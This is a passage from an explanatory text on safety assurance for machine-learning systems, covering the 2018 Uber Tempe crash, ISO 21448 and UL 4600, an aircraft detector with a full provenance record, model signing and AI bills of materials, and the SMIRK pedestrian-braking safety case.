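The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for which system's commands took priority. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. Its factory system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result, but in a British track test with a dummy pushing a bicycle, the car also stopped in time or slowed substantially. After the crash, Uber resolved the conflict between the systems by moving its radars to another frequency and working with Volvo on a priority rule.

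That left the operator to prevent the crash. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact, looked up about 1 second before, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react and prevent the crash, and named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

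The operator's inattention was also foreseeable. People are poor at watching for rare failures in automation, and they get worse as the automation improves. She had completed this route 73 times with the system driving. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to log unusual events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person, because a new tablet had made logging easier and Uber could run more cars that way. As a result, there was no second person in the car who could have noticed a hazard or might have objected to the television show.

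Uber banned phone use and had a camera pointed at every operator. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking the ban, dismissed nine and retrained the others. But supervisors rarely looked at the video unless someone reported a problem, and Uber could not document how often they did. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings. In process-assurance terms, Uber had a procedure and the means to check it, but almost no evidence that people followed it. Uber's policy also required a drug test after a crash, but nobody asked the operator to take one.

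The division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety plan, no safety department and no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations had the safety manager's duties but no background in safety management. The NTSB listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and inadequate oversight of operators as contributing causes, along with the pedestrian's drug-impaired decision to cross there and weak supervision by Arizona's transport department.

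Only the operator faced criminal charges. In 2019 an Arizona county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, and the company had already settled with members of the woman's family. A grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

### Unanticipated or unspecified

A situation is unanticipated if nobody involved thought of it, and unspecified if people knew about it but no requirement defined what the system should do. The two can look the same from inside the car, but they need different remedies.

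Uber clearly anticipated that pedestrians would cross the road away from a crossing. It trained its operators to watch for them, using motorised dummies on a closed course. The operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians while the system was driving, and Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The NTSB described the risk as "anticipated". Its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, called the crash "predictable" and pointed out that over 70% of pedestrian deaths happen between intersections. Even so, the software had no goal for a pedestrian who crossed outside a crossing.

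Tracing could have found that gap. If "pedestrian crosses away from a crossing" is on the list of hazards, a forward trace should lead to a software requirement and a test, as SR-7 led to line 214 in the valve example. At Uber it would have led only to the operator. Relying on a person can be acceptable during testing, but an auditor would then ask for evidence that operators pay attention, and would have found that nobody was watching the video of them.

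Uber's later changes also suggest that the gap was fixable. Uber changed the software to treat crossing anywhere as a possible goal for pedestrians and to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, software from September 2018 recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and the car began braking more than 4 seconds before it.

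The changing classifications are a harder case. Someone at Uber may have foreseen that a person with a bicycle would confuse the classifier, but the NTSB does not establish that anyone did, or that anyone realised each change would erase the record of the pedestrian's movement. A requirement about pedestrians would not have helped on its own, because the software never recognised her as one. A response that doesn't depend on recognition would have helped, such as slowing down for anything in the roadway that the software can't classify consistently. Her classification kept changing for about four seconds, which left plenty of time to respond.

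Such a rule has the same weaknesses as the conventional checkers described earlier. It would cause false alarms, the problem that led Uber to delay braking, and it would miss errors that the software makes consistently. For those errors the car needs a separate safeguard, such as independent braking or an attentive human. Uber had disabled the independent braking and barely checked whether the human was paying attention.

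### ISO 21448 and the four kinds of scenario

Uber's system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, so ISO 26262, which assumes that the intended function is safe, is of little help here. ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which ISO (2022) defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. These are hazardous limits in what the developers specified or in what the technology can do. A triggering condition is a circumstance that exposes such a limit.

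The Tempe crash involved both an insufficiency of specification (the missing goal for pedestrians) and a performance insufficiency (the unstable classification). The triggering condition was a person walking a bicycle across the road at night. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops supervising.

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. The examples here are illustrative.

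| Scenario | Example | Developer's task |
|---|---|---|
| Known, not hazardous | A pedestrian uses a marked crossing and the car stops | Keep it that way |
| Known, hazardous | A pedestrian crosses elsewhere and the car does not predict it | Change or restrict the function, then test it |
| Unknown, hazardous | A pedestrian's classification keeps changing, and nobody has realised that this erases her history | Search for such cases and show that the remaining risk is acceptable |
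| Unknown, not hazardous | An unfamiliar vehicle passes without trouble | None until someone finds it |

Developers first identify the hazards and set an acceptance criterion, such as no more than one accident in a given distance. They look for insufficiencies and triggering conditions, change the design where the risk is too high, and test the known scenarios. Then they use long road trials and simulation to look for hazardous scenarios they missed. As *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) explains, each one they find becomes a known scenario, and they estimate how likely the car is to meet the ones they haven't found. After release, the manufacturer monitors whether that estimate was accurate, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025).

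*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes the standard's explicit attention to unknown, unsafe scenarios as original. Finding a scenario is not enough, however. Uber's operators had encountered pedestrians during its 50,000 trips, so people at the company knew about the scenario, but it never became a requirement on the software.

*Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) notes that the SOTIF standard suggests 16 ways to evaluate the remaining risk but provides no method or metric for estimating how many hazardous scenarios exist or how often they occur. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) stresses that risk depends not only on the number of scenarios but also on how often each one occurs and how severe its outcome is, so one common scenario can contribute more risk than a thousand rare ones.

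According to *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023), neither ISO 21448 nor ISO 26262 defines "hazardous behaviour", although the definition of a hazard depends on that term. Two teams could therefore count different events and both claim to meet the same criterion.

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) makes the most serious objection, that the standard relies on developers being able to write complete enough specifications before deployment. Exploration reduces the number of unknown scenarios, but streets change and new scenarios appear. Monitoring after release helps, but it may reveal a scenario only after the car has handled it badly.

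ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* could not have applied to the Tempe car. It covers series-production vehicles, not prototypes, and ISO published the preliminary version in 2019, the year after the crash. The current first edition followed in June 2022, and a working draft of the next edition was under study in July 2026.

### UL 4600 and the safety case

UL 4600, the *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (UL, 2020), requires the developer of an autonomous vehicle to produce a complete safety case built from explicit claims. The developer decides how to argue each claim and what evidence to offer. The standard includes long lists of prompts, which are topics the developer has to consider, such as risk analysis, the design process, testing, tools, data integrity and interaction with people. The developer assesses its own case, and an independent assessor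 then examines it.

Prompts work well for unspecified situations. If a prompt had required Uber to explain how the vehicle predicts the movement of people away from crossings, Uber would have had to write down that the system assigned them no goal. An assessor could then have rejected the argument or asked what else protected those people. But a list of prompts covers only what its writers thought of and what the developer adds. For unanticipated situations, the developer has to argue that the vehicle responds safely when it cannot reliably interpret its surroundings, and the assessor has to judge that argument without knowing what will cause the failure.

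The current third edition of UL 4600, published in March 2023, added self-driving trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) describes ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 as insufficient for cars that take over the whole driving task, and UL 4600 and the newer ISO 5083 as filling the gap.

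UL 4600 would still fit the Tempe test poorly. The standard, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), assumes that no human supervises the driving, whereas Uber relied entirely on a human supervisor to guard against its software's known limits. In 2019, before UL 4600 was published, the NTSB noted that it was not expected to give comprehensive guidance for testing.

In March 2015, three years before the crash, SAE published J3018, guidance for supervised prototypes that covers the training and oversight of test operators. Following it was voluntary, and Arizona did not require Uber to submit any application or safety plan. When the NTSB finished its report 20 months after the crash, other companies could still test in Arizona the way Uber had.

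## An aircraft detector with a complete record of its data, code and weights

Pilots have to look out for other aircraft, and an aircraft with nobody on board needs a sensor to do this. Gariel and colleagues, who worked at the San Francisco company Xwing, built their certification framework around a neural network that finds aircraft in camera images. Engineers can use physics to model a radar, from the pulse it sends to the echo it receives. They can't model a camera the same way because too much is unknown, such as the haze, the glare and whatever lies behind the other aircraft. Under the framework, developers therefore train a network, measure how well it does, and keep a record that lets someone else check the measurement and rebuild the network.

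A deterministic network's output depends on five things: the training code, the starting weights, the training data, the code that runs the network and the input image. Only the image changes in flight, so an investigator who can identify the other four exactly can reproduce the detector's output for any image it was given.

### From flight conditions to the certification dataset

The developer first lists the conditions the aircraft will meet, including location, weather, time of day, traffic and camera type, and estimates how often each will occur. The developer then sets two groups of requirements. Runtime requirements cover properties such as speed and execution errors, which engineers can check by ordinary methods. Performance requirements limit missed aircraft and false alarms, with separate limits for particular situations, such as when an intruding aircraft is very close.

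The developer then collects images in roughly the proportions found in real flying, trains the network, converts it to run on the aircraft's computer, and tests the result. The training code needs no runtime guarantees because it does not run in flight. Gariel and colleagues also include guardrails, such as limits on the manoeuvres the network can cause or an alarm when a detected aircraft repeatedly appears and disappears between video frames, but leave their design to future work.

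The final test uses a certification dataset, which the developer keeps apart from everything used in training. Ideally an independent party collects it. At a minimum, it comes from separate flights, and somebody must be able to verify that none of its images were used in training. Separate flights matter because consecutive video frames are nearly identical. If frame 100 is used in training and frame 101 in the test, an automatic check for duplicates finds nothing wrong, even though the network has trained on almost the same image.

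The arrangement supports one inference, that acceptable performance on this dataset implies acceptable performance in the operational domain. The inference holds only if the dataset covers the domain, including its edges. It also weakens when a developer looks at the score and retrains, because this starts to fit the network to the test.

### The detector's results

The detector was a demonstration, and its makers say it was not meant for certification. It started from weights already trained on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs, and was then trained on 724 flight images, with 50 passes through the set. On 379 test images it reached an average precision of 79%. This score combines the share of aircraft the detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct, so it does not mean the detector finds 79% of aircraft.

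Gariel and colleagues also divided the test images into four groups by distance, from 0–375 metres to 1,115–1,500 metres. The detector unsurprisingly did better at close range, but avoiding collisions depends on detecting aircraft while they are still far away. If two light aircraft approach each other at a combined 120 metres per second, a detection at 1,500 metres leaves 12.5 seconds to react, and one at 375 metres leaves about three.

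Even a perfect score on 379 images would be weak evidence. If the images were independent and the detector missed nothing, its true miss rate could still be as high as 0.8% (the usual 95% limit is about 3 divided by the number of tests). These images were not independent, because they came from a series of encounters. The paper describes splitting the labelled images into two sets. Its framework requires the sets to come from different flights, but the paper does not say that they did.

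The starting weights are a smaller gap. A hash can identify them exactly, which is enough to repeat the training run, but it does not give the history of the photographs used to train them or show whether any of those photographs resemble the test images.

### Building the record

The record identifies files by their hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number. Changing a single pixel in an image gives a completely different number, so an altered file no longer matches its recorded hash.

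Xwing's tooling keeps each camera image unchanged but lets people revise its labels. Software drew the first box around each intruder using radar and ADS-B, the position that aircraft broadcast by radio. Some boxes were inaccurate because of errors in the broadcasts or poor camera calibration. People corrected them in CVAT, an open-source labelling tool, and committed the corrections to git, a version-control system. Git's history keeps both the old and new boxes, with the date of the change.

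Each dataset is a list of image hashes and label versions. DVC, a tool that extends git to large files, manages the images in bulk storage, and git stores only the list. Two datasets can share an image but use different versions of its label, and anyone with access can rebuild a dataset as it stood on a given day. This is manageable for 724 images, but hardly for a training set that covers much of the web.

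When a training job starts, the software records the version of every code and data repository, along with the libraries, graphics processors (GPUs) and drivers used. The finished model file gets an entry listing its random seeds, starting weights, datasets and test scores. Companies usually keep these entries in a model registry, a catalogue that gives each model an identifier and a status, such as "approved for flight test".

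The last link is the operating log, which should record the time, the image hash and the model identifier for each prediction. Xwing's demonstration stopped before this point, as do many others. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies and found many provenance records and audit logs, but few systems that connect a model's history to its behaviour in use and to the people accountable for it. A detector makes no prediction when it misses an aircraft, so the log needs an entry for every frame, including those with no detections.

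### Signatures

Someone who can replace a model file can often replace the list of hashes too. To guard against this, the developer signs the list with a private key, and others check the digital signature with the matching public key.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) sorts signed statements, or attestations, by what they claim. An integrity claim gives a model's hash, and a provenance claim gives the process and inputs that produced the model. A property claim might give the model's score on a named test. Every claim identifies who made it, and the user decides whether to trust that party. If a claim turns out to be false, the signature remains valid, but the signatory loses credibility.

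A model usually consists of several files. The signing tool hashes each one, puts the hashes into a manifest and signs the manifest. The user's software recomputes the hashes and accepts the model only if they all match the manifest. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing as soon as training ends, since an insider could otherwise swap the file before publication. It also recommends verifying the model again just before loading.

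The tools for this are recent. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced an open-source library that signs models of any format and size. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. *Sentry* (2025) applies signing to datasets.

Signatures on a dataset and a model do not prove that the model was trained on that dataset. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that current approaches cannot efficiently bind the two cryptographically. The developer can sign a statement that the model came from the dataset, but an outsider would have to retrain the model to check that statement directly.

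### Rebuilding the model

Gariel and colleagues designed their record so that retraining would reproduce the same model byte for byte. Rounding makes this difficult because the order of addition can change the result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary between runs. Tiny differences in early steps can grow into noticeably different weights.

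The Xwing team made both GPU operations and image preparation deterministic. They describe the training as fully repeatable, but report no comparison of two runs. They were right to record the GPU and driver as well, because another chip may round differently. But an aircraft can stay in service for decades, so an exact rebuild might one day require a processor that is no longer sold. An auditor could instead retrain on new hardware and compare test scores, but that is a weaker check because two models with equal scores can fail on different images.

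Engineers often quantise a network after training, storing each weight in, say, 4 bits instead of 16 so that it runs on a smaller computer. This step can also break the chain, because the model that flies then differs from the one that was trained. Gariel and colleagues want developers to measure performance on the version that flies, or to show that the two differ only within acceptable bounds.

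Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined this step for language models that people run on their own computers. Of the 200 most-downloaded repositories in the common GGUF format, 198 contained usable files. None recorded the full build environment, such as the compiler and its floating-point settings, so none gave an outsider enough information to rebuild the quantised file exactly. This is partly because the format has no field for the build environment.

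The result of zero out of 198 makes the problem look worse than it is, because most of the trouble was missing records, which publishers could easily fix. For four repositories that disclosed their other inputs, Liu and Tsai supplied two missing settings and rebuilt seven of eight files bit for bit on one common type of processor, and five of eight on another. They also found a compiler setting that gave identical output on every platform they tested, with almost no loss of quality. Until publishers keep these records, a signature on the original weights can't be used to verify the quantised file, whose own signature shows only who released it.

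### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a program's components. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of the minimum information such a record should contain for an AI system. For the aircraft detector, this would include the model's hash and the earlier model it was developed from, which here means the COCO weights. The entry for each dataset would include a hash, the origin, the collection method, the labelling steps, the creator, and whether the data are personal or otherwise sensitive. The record would also name the algorithm that produced the model's hash, which is useful because older algorithms such as MD5 no longer protect against deliberate forgery.

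The list is voluntary, and it describes a bill of materials alone as "not sufficient" for security. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance* reports that Allan Friedman, who led this work at the US cybersecurity agency CISA until July 2025, liked much of the list but called many of its categories hard to measure or even define consistently across organisations. CISA's July 2026 update to its general software list added no fields specific to AI. It added a signature field but left full verification of a list's accuracy out of scope, according to Help Net Security's *CISA sets a new SBOM baseline* (2026).

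Current practice falls well short of the G7 list. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated bills of materials for 97,940 public models on Hugging Face.

| Item | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Name and version | 100% |
| Licence | 73% |
| Training or other datasets named | 39% |
| Training settings (hyperparameters) | 25% |
| Known technical limitations | 17% |
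| Description with real content | 0.2% |

Nearly every model had something in the description field, but only 211 descriptions went beyond placeholder text. A few other fields, including intended use, were empty for all 97,940 models, probably because of the generating tool rather than the publishers. Erfan and colleagues accept that how the tool extracts information may have affected their results. The publishers were not seeking certification, so the figures show what documentation an aircraft maker would get by starting from a typical public model.

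### Records of people

The record should name the people who collected and labelled the images, reviewed the labels and approved the model. An unsigned Git commit is weak evidence of who made it, because the name on it is whatever the user typed into the settings.

Labellers are easy to overlook. *SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines eight roles for developing machine learning securely, from business stakeholder to security engineer, and applies them to a pedestrian detector. None is specifically a labeller or an independent assessor. The driverless-train project described earlier was more careful and required labellers to pass a test on the guideline. An assessor would want each batch of labels linked to the labeller's test result.

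Independence has to cover the evidence as well as the people. In *Towards a Risk-Based Continuous Auditing-Based Certification for Machine Learning*, Knoblauch and Großmann (2023) point out that much of the evidence comes from the developer's premises, where the developer could alter it. They propose collecting it inside protected hardware and passing it through a standard interface to an outside party, which evaluates it and issues or withdraws a certificate automatically. They designed this for models that change often. A frozen aircraft detector has less need for automatic certificates but would still benefit from protected evidence collection.

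Certification schemes do not yet fully cover data. *AI Assessment in Practice*, by Forster, Schilling and colleagues, describes a scheme that uses the project-tracking software Jira to link 139 objectives to the evidence for each. The scheme's developers had not yet added the objectives on data governance.

All these names create a privacy problem. A developer can give each labeller a code and keep the key elsewhere, with access for auditors. For the data, *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) favours references and hashes over copying raw datasets into the bill of materials. Hashing works well for photographs, but the hash of a short identifier is easy to reverse. Xwing stored the callsigns of intruding aircraft, and a private plane's callsign is often its registration number. There are fewer than a million possible US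 registrations, so a laptop could hash them all and find the match within seconds. Deletion is a harder problem, because once a developer erases an image at somebody's request, nobody can rebuild the model exactly. The image's hash still shows that the model used it.

### A bad batch of labels, traced both ways

Suppose a company keeps these records for a similar detector. The example is invented.

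| Record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Label batch L-17 | 40 images; labeller P-06; reviewer P-11 checked 4 of them |
| Dataset D-12 | 724 images, including L-17 |
| Model M-5 | Trained on D-12 |
| Model M-5q | Quantised version of M-5, for the aircraft's computer |
| Dataset D-13 | D-12 without L-17, plus 60 images from a new camera |
| Model M-6 | Trained on D-13, starting from the weights of M-5 |
| Certification dataset C-2 | 379 images from separate flights; P-06 labelled 50 of them |

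P-06 misread the guideline and deleted the box around any aircraft less than 15 pixels wide. With a typical camera, a light aircraft 1,500 metres away might span a dozen pixels, so training on the batch taught the network to treat distant aircraft as background. The error affected 10 of the 40 images. If P-11 picked four at random, there was a 30% chance that none of them showed it. The record would then contain a genuine approval of incorrect labels, with the right name and date.

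When somebody notices the fault, the company traces the batch forward. L-17 is in D-12, which leads to M-5 and then to M-5q. The trace has to follow starting weights as well as data, because M-6 started from the weights of M-5 and may have inherited the fault, even though its dataset, D-13, leaves the batch out. The operating logs then show which aircraft flew with M-5q or M-6, and when.

The company can also use the labeller's code to trace the error. P-06 presumably made the same mistake elsewhere, including in the 50 certification images. On those images, missing a distant aircraft counts as correct and detecting it counts as a false alarm. The company therefore has to correct C-2 and repeat the tests for every model, including those that never used L-17.

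Suppose nobody noticed the labels. One evening in August, a safety pilot sees an aircraft 1,300 metres away, with the sun low behind it, and the detector reports nothing. The log records the frame and the model, M-6. Engineers run M-6 on the stored frame and get the same miss, which makes a temporary hardware fault unlikely. They use the registry to trace M-6 to D-13, then through the model's starting weights to M-5, D-12 and L-17, where they find the missing boxes.

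They also look at the conditions stored with each image. Xwing recorded the distance to the intruder, the time of day, and the position and orientation of the camera aircraft, which together show where the sun was. In this example, only 9 of the 744 images in D-13 have a low sun in view, and none of those shows an aircraft beyond 1,000 metres. The engineers now have two possible causes for the miss, the deleted boxes and the shortage of evening images, and they can't determine from the record which one was responsible.

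To find out more, the engineers can correct L-17, retrain M-5 and then M-6 with everything else unchanged, and test the August frame again. They can then repeat the experiment with L-17 uncorrected and extra evening images added. They need to run each version with several random seeds, because a new seed alone might change the result on a single frame. If the corrected labels fix the miss every time and the evening images never do, the labels probably caused it. The engineers would still not know what the network responds to in the image. Gariel and colleagues suggest investigating this with explanation tools such as LIME, which estimates how much each part of an image influenced the output. LIME might highlight the glare around the sun, which would be a reason to try the evening images first.

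## A pedestrian braking system with a published safety case

Complete records let engineers rebuild a model and trace its faults, but someone still has to use them to argue that the system is safe. SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency-braking system that a group of Swedish companies and researchers built for a driving simulator. Markus Borg and colleagues published its code, 185 gigabytes of images and a full safety case, described in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. They believe it was the first completely open safety case for a machine-learning component in a driver-assistance system. They warn that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real car.

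SMIRK's radar detects objects ahead. If the car would hit an object within 4 seconds, a neural network searches the camera image for a pedestrian and draws a box around any it finds. A second network checks whether the contents of the box resemble the training images, and a few hand-written rules reject implausible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If every check passes, SMIRK brakes as hard as it can. Its operational design domain is deliberately limited to easy conditions, namely a single-lane country road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line.

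### How AMLAS builds the argument

The safety case follows AMLAS, a method from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes six stages that run alongside ordinary development. Each stage produces part of the safety argument.

The argument is structured as a tree, and its top claim is that the component meets its safety requirements in the stated environment. Developers split this claim into narrower ones until a document, such as a test report, can support each one. They also record their assumptions and their reasons for arguing as they do. AMLAS supplies a template for each stage, and developers complete the templates with 34 documents.

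Holloway and Graydon had to extract the two arguments in DO-178C from its objectives, but AMLAS makes a similar division explicit. Test results directly support the claim that the model meets its requirements. The records of data and training give reasons for confidence in that claim and attach to it at marked points.

This table follows one SMIRK requirement, that the system must not miss pedestrians, through the six stages.

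| Stage | What AMLAS asks for | SMIRK's record |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Safety requirements for the component, based on the system's hazards | Brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent |
| Requirements | Measurable requirements for the model | Miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, whatever their pose, size or appearance |
| Data | Separate datasets for development, internal testing and verification | 4,928 simulated scenarios with eight human figures |
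| Learning | A log of design decisions and a test by the developers | 173 misses in 61,845 images within 50 metres (0.28%) |
| Verification | Independent tests on data the developers have not seen | 165 misses in 92,592 images (0.18%), or 2,927 (3.2%) with the check for unfamiliar inputs switched on |
| Deployment | Tests of the whole system | Braked in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and avoided a collision in 23 |

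### Where the requirements came from

SMIRK's hazard analysis found two dangers. The system might miss a pedestrian, which could be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It might also brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which the developers call ghost braking. They judged this slightly less severe but much harder for the driver to counteract.

AMLAS explicitly assumes that the system's safety requirements are correct and leaves the proof to the safety case for the whole vehicle. A mistake in those requirements would therefore go undetected through all six stages, just as the wrong pressure limit would go undetected through every link in the valve's trace.

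This concern applies to SMIRK's numbers. The 4-second limit came from an earlier research system, and the developers checked it against braking distances. At 70 km/h a car travels 78 metres in 4 seconds, which fits SMIRK's requirement to identify pedestrians within 80 metres with 93% accuracy. But the 93% figure came from an illustrative example in the AMLAS guidance, and an earlier research paper inspired the 7% limit on misses. Borg and colleagues checked that SMIRK could meet such figures, which does not show that a car that meets them is safe enough. The valve's limit of one failure in 200 demands followed from how often its owner would tolerate a burst vessel, and the SMIRK paper has no equivalent calculation.

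The paper also tests one requirement against the wrong limit. The requirement is that in 99% of five-frame sequences, SMIRK must not miss a pedestrian in more than one frame, but the table of results allows 3% of sequences to fail instead of 1%. In the verification test of the complete component, 2.3% failed, which meets the limit in the table but not the one in the requirement. Tracing the test back to the requirement should have caught this.

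AMLAS offers some protection against bad requirements. It calls for developers to have experts review them or to test them in simulation, and to return to earlier stages when later work exposes a problem. The SMIRK group held a formal inspection in which reviewers read the requirements separately, then met to compare findings. The group then added the requirements that SMIRK recognise pedestrians of any size and appearance. York has since published companion guidance, known as SACE, that covers the safety of the whole autonomous system, including the hazards and requirements that AMLAS takes as given. A developer who uses only AMLAS has to justify those hazards and requirements by other means.

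### Four properties of the data

SMIRK's data requirements follow *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019), which lists four properties that a dataset should have.

| Property | Meaning | Example from SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | The data match the conditions in which the system will work | Images show the road from the car's own camera position, with no heavy snow |
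| Complete | The data cover the full range of those conditions | Pedestrians appear from 10 to 100 metres away, from standing still to running at 15 km/h |
| Balanced | No important group is too rare within the dataset | Men, women and children all appear in reasonable numbers |
| Accurate | Measurements and labels are correct | Each box contains the whole pedestrian and is at most 10% too large in any dimension |

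Developers can appear to meet a requirement of this kind while leaving out some of the cases it covers. The completeness requirement includes pedestrians who are standing still, but the scripts that generated the images list only speeds of 1, 2, 3 and 4 metres per second. The later system tests partly make up for this omission, because three of them had a stationary pedestrian and SMIRK braked each time.

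The training data is also less balanced than the full set of pedestrian figures. The developers based the mix of figures on deadly pedestrian accidents in Sweden, then raised the share of women to reduce possible bias. The eight figures are 50% men, 37.5% women and 12.5% children. But the developers put different figures in each dataset to keep the tests independent, and the training set has two men, one woman and no children.

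Labelling images accurately is easier in a simulator, because the software records which pixels belong to the pedestrian. With real photographs, people have to decide who counts as a pedestrian. Ashmore and colleagues ask, for example, whether somebody walking astride a bicycle is a pedestrian or a cyclist.

Relevance is the hardest property to show with simulated images. Ashmore and colleagues call it an open problem to show that synthetic data suit the real world and not just the quirks of one simulation. The SMIRK developers met the problem mainly in images without pedestrians. A real country road has signs, bins and animals, any of which a network might mistake for a person. The simulator shows only the objects that somebody scripts, and little else changes apart from the clouds. The developers had to add images of cylinders before the network could tell pedestrians from plain shapes.

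AMLAS accepts simulation but requires evidence that the simulator represents the real operating environment. SMIRK does not need this evidence because the simulator is its operating environment. The safety case is therefore internally consistent, but it provides little evidence about how the system would perform in a car on a road. Borg and colleagues expect SMIRK's requirements to carry over to real vehicles, and the data and deployment stages to change most. In earlier work, they found that very similar tests can give considerably different results in two simulators.

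### Training, verification and 25 test drives

The pedestrian detector is YOLOv5s, an open-source network with about 7.5 million weights. The developers trained it from scratch with ten passes through the training images. The network gives each detection a confidence score, and the developers set the cut-off at 0.448 to limit false alarms.

The developers then tested the model on two human figures that were not in its training data. Infotiv, another company in the project, carried out the verification with engineers who had no part in developing the model. Their 208,884 images showed three more new figures: a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker. This follows AMLAS well, because Hawkins and colleagues want testers to look for realistic ways to make the model fail and to hide the verification data from developers.

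For the system tests, the group varied the pedestrian's appearance, starting point, distance, speed and direction, along with the car's speed. From the 2,430 possible combinations, the group chose 25 that together include every pair of conditions, such as a child and a fast car, at least once.

SMIRK passed a test if it braked, so its two collisions count as passes. In one of them, a pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second. SMIRK braked immediately, but the car was still travelling at 15.99 metres per second when it hit her. An assessor should ask why the car slowed so little, since it had about a second before the collision and even half a second of hard braking should have slowed it by several metres per second. The way the simulator models brakes may explain the result, but braking is a poor pass criterion if the car hardly slows down.

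### Rejecting unfamiliar inputs

The detector alone exceeded SMIRK's limit of one false alarm per 1,000 images within 80 metres. In the verification test it raised 330 in 158,066 images, about twice the limit. Roughly half came from pyramids. The rest came from children, and counted as false alarms because the predicted box overlapped the correct box by less than half, although braking would have been right.

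SMIRK therefore has a runtime monitor, which the developers call a safety cage. Its main part is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to about 3% of its size and then tries to rebuild the original. The developers trained it on the same figures as the detector, so it should rebuild similar people well and strange objects badly. The monitor averages the squared differences between the original pixels and the rebuilt ones. If the average exceeds 0.004, SMIRK rejects the object and does not brake.

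Suppose an image had only three pixels, with brightness 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. If the autoencoder rebuilds them as 0.25, 0.5 and 0.85, the squared errors are 0.0025, 0 and 0.0025. Their average is about 0.0017, so SMIRK accepts the image. If the autoencoder instead rebuilds them as 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8, the average is about 0.0067, so SMIRK rejects the image.

The developers first gave the autoencoder the whole camera image, but the background obscured the difference between a person and a cone, so they now give it only the area inside the detector's box. The autoencoder was also unreliable at close range, probably because few training images showed pedestrians that near, so SMIRK ignores its output for objects less than 10 metres away.

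| Verification images within 80 metres | Detector alone | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 330 | 23 |
| Missed pedestrians | 210 | 2,972 |

The monitor rejected every plain shape and brought false alarms well below the limit, but it also made the system miss nine more pedestrians for every false alarm it removed. This may still be a sensible trade for a driver-assistance system, since an alert driver can brake for a pedestrian that SMIRK misses but can do little about sudden ghost braking. The Tempe crash showed how much this reasoning depends on the driver being alert. In a car without a driver, ignoring unfamiliar objects in the road by default would be dangerous.

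All 2,762 extra misses happened within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them, or 92%, involved the construction worker. His count can be read from the published results for men, women and children because he is the only man in the verification data. The autoencoder was not trained on anyone dressed like him, which is presumably why it reconstructed him badly.

This does not show in SMIRK's overall miss rate of 3.2%. Each of the three figures went through the same scenarios, so the construction worker should appear in about 29,000 images within 50 metres. SMIRK would then miss him in about 9% of them, which is over the 7% limit, although under the requirements a pedestrian's appearance should not matter. Borg and colleagues examined children separately, calling them the most troublesome group, and found a miss rate of only 0.81%. They report no such check for the construction worker.

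A few missed frames would matter less if SMIRK could recover in the next one. AMLAS gives the example of a system that decides by a majority of several frames, so that one error does no harm. SMIRK, however, keeps rejecting an object once it has rejected it, whatever later frames show. A single wrong rejection before braking starts could therefore prevent SMIRK from braking for that pedestrian. The construction worker appeared in four of the 25 system tests and again in four repeats with slightly altered numbers, and SMIRK braked every time. But if it failed for him in 9% of encounters, it would still pass eight independent tests nearly half the time.

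### Unfamiliar does not mean unsafe

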